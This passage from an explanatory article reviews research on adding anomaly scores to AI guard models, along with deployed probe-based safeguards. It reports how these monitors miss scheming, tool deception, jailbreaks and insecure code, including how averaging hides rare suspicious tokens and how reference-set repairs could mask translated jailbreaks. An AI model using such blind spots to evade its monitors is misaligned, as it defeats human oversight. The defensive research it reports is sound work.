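Each of these combinations catches less than 10% of the conversations with tool deception or insecure code. Feng and colleagues explain the perplexity results by looking at individual tokens. In a sycophantic reply, flattering words raise the surprisal of many tokens. In a conversation with tool deception, only a few tokens have high surprisal, and averaging over the whole conversation dilutes their effect. Adding perplexity reduced recall on hidden tool use from 2.8% to 0.1%, probably because predictable text gave these conversations low perplexity scores that partly offset the guard model's scores.

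For Mahalanobis distance, the researchers projected the hidden states of a Qwen2.5 guard model onto a few main directions. Familiar conversations lie mostly along one line that runs from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies also lie near that line, so their distances are fairly normal. Insecure code and tool deception lie further away, and they show the largest relative gains from adding the distance.

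Recall on insecure code rose from zero to 3.2% on that model, a large relative gain that still leaves about 97% of the cases undetected. The guard model gives these conversations such low risk scores that even a clearly unusual distance rarely pushes the sum above the threshold.

Feng and colleagues also tried an ensemble of five guard models, taking the highest of their scores. Its average recall was 37.1%, slightly lower than a single guard model's. The five models gave highly correlated scores, so they tended to miss the same conversations.

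### A larger guard model or more labels

Feng and colleagues say that adding anomaly detection can help more than making the guard model 20 times larger. In their comparison of guard models from the Qwen2.5 family, the 1.5-billion-parameter model with both anomaly scores had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for the 32-billion-parameter model alone. The smaller system caught more jailbreaks and much more scheming, but fewer cases of controlling behaviour.

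The result doesn't hold for the Gemma 2 family, where the 2-billion-parameter model with both scores reached 34.8%, while the 27-billion-parameter guard model alone reached 40.4%. The Qwen2.5 result requires both scores, since the small model reached only 34.1% with Mahalanobis distance alone. Perplexity requires a second fine-tuned model, which adds compute, but the small system still needs far less than a 32-billion-parameter model.

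Another alternative is to train on a wider range of failures. For each held-out failure, the researchers trained a guard model on the original data plus the other six failures. The table compares these models with the anomaly scores, again on Gemma 2 9B.

| Recall on | Original guard | With both anomaly scores | Trained on six other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% | 61.2% |
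| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.7% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 2.2% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.9% |

The anomaly scores did best on jailbreaks, but the extra labels helped far more with scheming and tool deception. This is partly because some failures resemble each other. Training on one kind of tool deception helps a model detect the other, but a developer facing a completely new failure wouldn't have that help. Feng and colleagues conclude that varied training data doesn't reliably solve the problem. That seems fair, but their figures don't show that anomaly scores solve it more reliably. The two approaches could also be combined, but this experiment didn't test that.

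### Harmless conversations in Swahili

To measure false alarms on unfamiliar text, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. They kept the thresholds that flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Monitor | Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Guard alone | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 98.4% |
| With both | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference set | 7.6% |

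The score that added the most recall on its own also made the system unusable for Swahili speakers. The guard model flagged 0% of the Swahili conversations, but this is hard to interpret because MOOD has no harmful conversations in Swahili. A guard model that couldn't understand the language might also flag nothing.

The repair needed few examples. Suppose the reference set has 40,000 conversations that vary in some direction with a standard deviation of 1, and Swahili conversations lie 100 units away in that direction. That direction then adds 10,000 to each Swahili conversation's squared distance. Adding twenty Swahili conversations to the reference set raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 6, even though they make up only 0.05% of the enlarged set (0.0005 × 100² = 5). The addition to the squared distance then falls to about 1,700.

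This calculation also suggests that the repair could make some attacks harder to detect, because the larger variance reduces the distance of everything in that direction, including a jailbreak translated into Swahili. Average recall stayed at 44.8% after the repair, but the benchmark had no harmful Swahili conversations, so it couldn't measure any loss of recall on them.

The result supports Feng and colleagues' proposal to add unusual harmless conversations to the reference set, but it covers only one language, and the test conversations all came from the same translation process. Real Swahili speakers might write differently, mix in English or raise local subjects. Even after the repair, the system flagged 7.6% of the Swahili conversations, well above the intended 1%.

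Collecting 20 examples each for hundreds of languages, professions and file formats would not be expensive. Knowing which ones are missing is harder, and a developer may find out only when users complain. A new subject might also need more examples than a new language if its conversations vary more, but the experiment didn't test this.

An alternative anomaly score caused far fewer false alarms. The researchers asked an instruction-trained model how certain it was that a conversation complied with a written set of rules, and used its uncertainty as the score. Combining this score with the guard model raised average recall to 41.2% and flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations, but it slightly lowered recall on the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

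### After a flag

If the system blocks every flagged conversation, each false alarm becomes a refusal. With the unrepaired Mahalanobis score, the system would refuse Swahili speakers almost every time.

Another option is to send flagged conversations to a slower, more accurate check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a safeguard for Anthropic's Claude models. In the first stage, a probe (a small classifier that reads the protected model's hidden states) monitors every exchange. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier, and the whole system marked only 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. Because flagged exchanges get a second check, the probe can be much more sensitive than a filter that blocks by itself.

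For the exchanges it passes on, this system also adds two scores, weighting the probe's by 0.55 and the second classifier's by 0.45. Both learned from labelled examples. Cunningham and colleagues found that adding a probe to an external classifier worked better than adding a second external classifier, because the probe's scores were less correlated with the first classifier's. The poor result of the five-model ensemble in MOOD fits this pattern.

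An anomaly score could replace the probe, but the second check would then have to recognize unfamiliar attacks. If the anomaly score flags 70% of new jailbreaks and the second check recognizes 60% of those, the system catches 42%. If the second check is the original guard model with its usual threshold, the system can't catch anything the guard model would miss alone. To catch more, the second check would need a lower threshold for unfamiliar conversations or a more capable model.

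*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a system that accepts prompts with a low probe score, flags those with a high score, and sends the rest to a large language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to the larger model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the model alone, although the margin of error was wide. Flagging high scores without a second check suits a probe that has learned to recognize harm, because a very high score is good evidence of an attack. But a very high anomaly score may only mean that the user writes in Swahili, so it would be safer to send every prompt with a high anomaly score to the second check.

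A system can also answer normally and log the conversation for review. This doesn't stop the attack, and reviewers would spend most of their time on false alarms, but their decisions give the developer labels to use later.

Yang and colleagues retrain the guard model after each flag. Their guard is a version of GPT-2, and it flags prompts by their Mahalanobis distance to the nearer of two groups, safe and unsafe. The detector had a recall of 95.5% on ten kinds of jailbreak. The method still depends on attack labels, because training also used 17,176 jailbreak prompts to push jailbreaks away from ordinary text. The threshold was the 99th percentile of the training scores, which should give a false alarm rate of about 1%, but the published precision implies that the detector flagged about 3.5% of the familiar prompts in the test.

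The guard model typically reached its best recall on a new kind of attack after two retraining updates. But Yang and colleagues retrained it only on flagged prompts that really were jailbreaks. In a real service, some flagged prompts would be harmless, and treating them as unsafe would teach the guard model to block more like them. Harmless anomalies belong in the reference set instead, so someone has to decide whether an anomalous conversation is a jailbreak or harmless before the developer can safely learn from it.

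### Anomaly scores in deployed safeguards

Developers' accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe safeguards built mainly from trained classifiers. Anthropic's system consists of a probe and a fine-tuned language model, both trained on labelled data, and its description doesn't mention an anomaly score. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages. The first is a fast classifier that checks whether a conversation concerns a high-risk topic such as biology.

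Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the misuse probes Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini. They compare existing probes, new probes and prompted language models, but no anomaly detectors. They report that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, so unfamiliar inputs are a known problem for these systems. Their remedies are better probe designs, more varied training data and a language model for uncertain cases.

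Google DeepMind tested perplexity filters on Gemini as a defence against injected instructions, and NVIDIA offers perplexity rules in its guardrails library. Neither is evidence that a major chatbot relies on an anomaly score. But companies don't publish every detail of their safeguards, so some may use anomaly scores internally, for instance to choose conversations for review.
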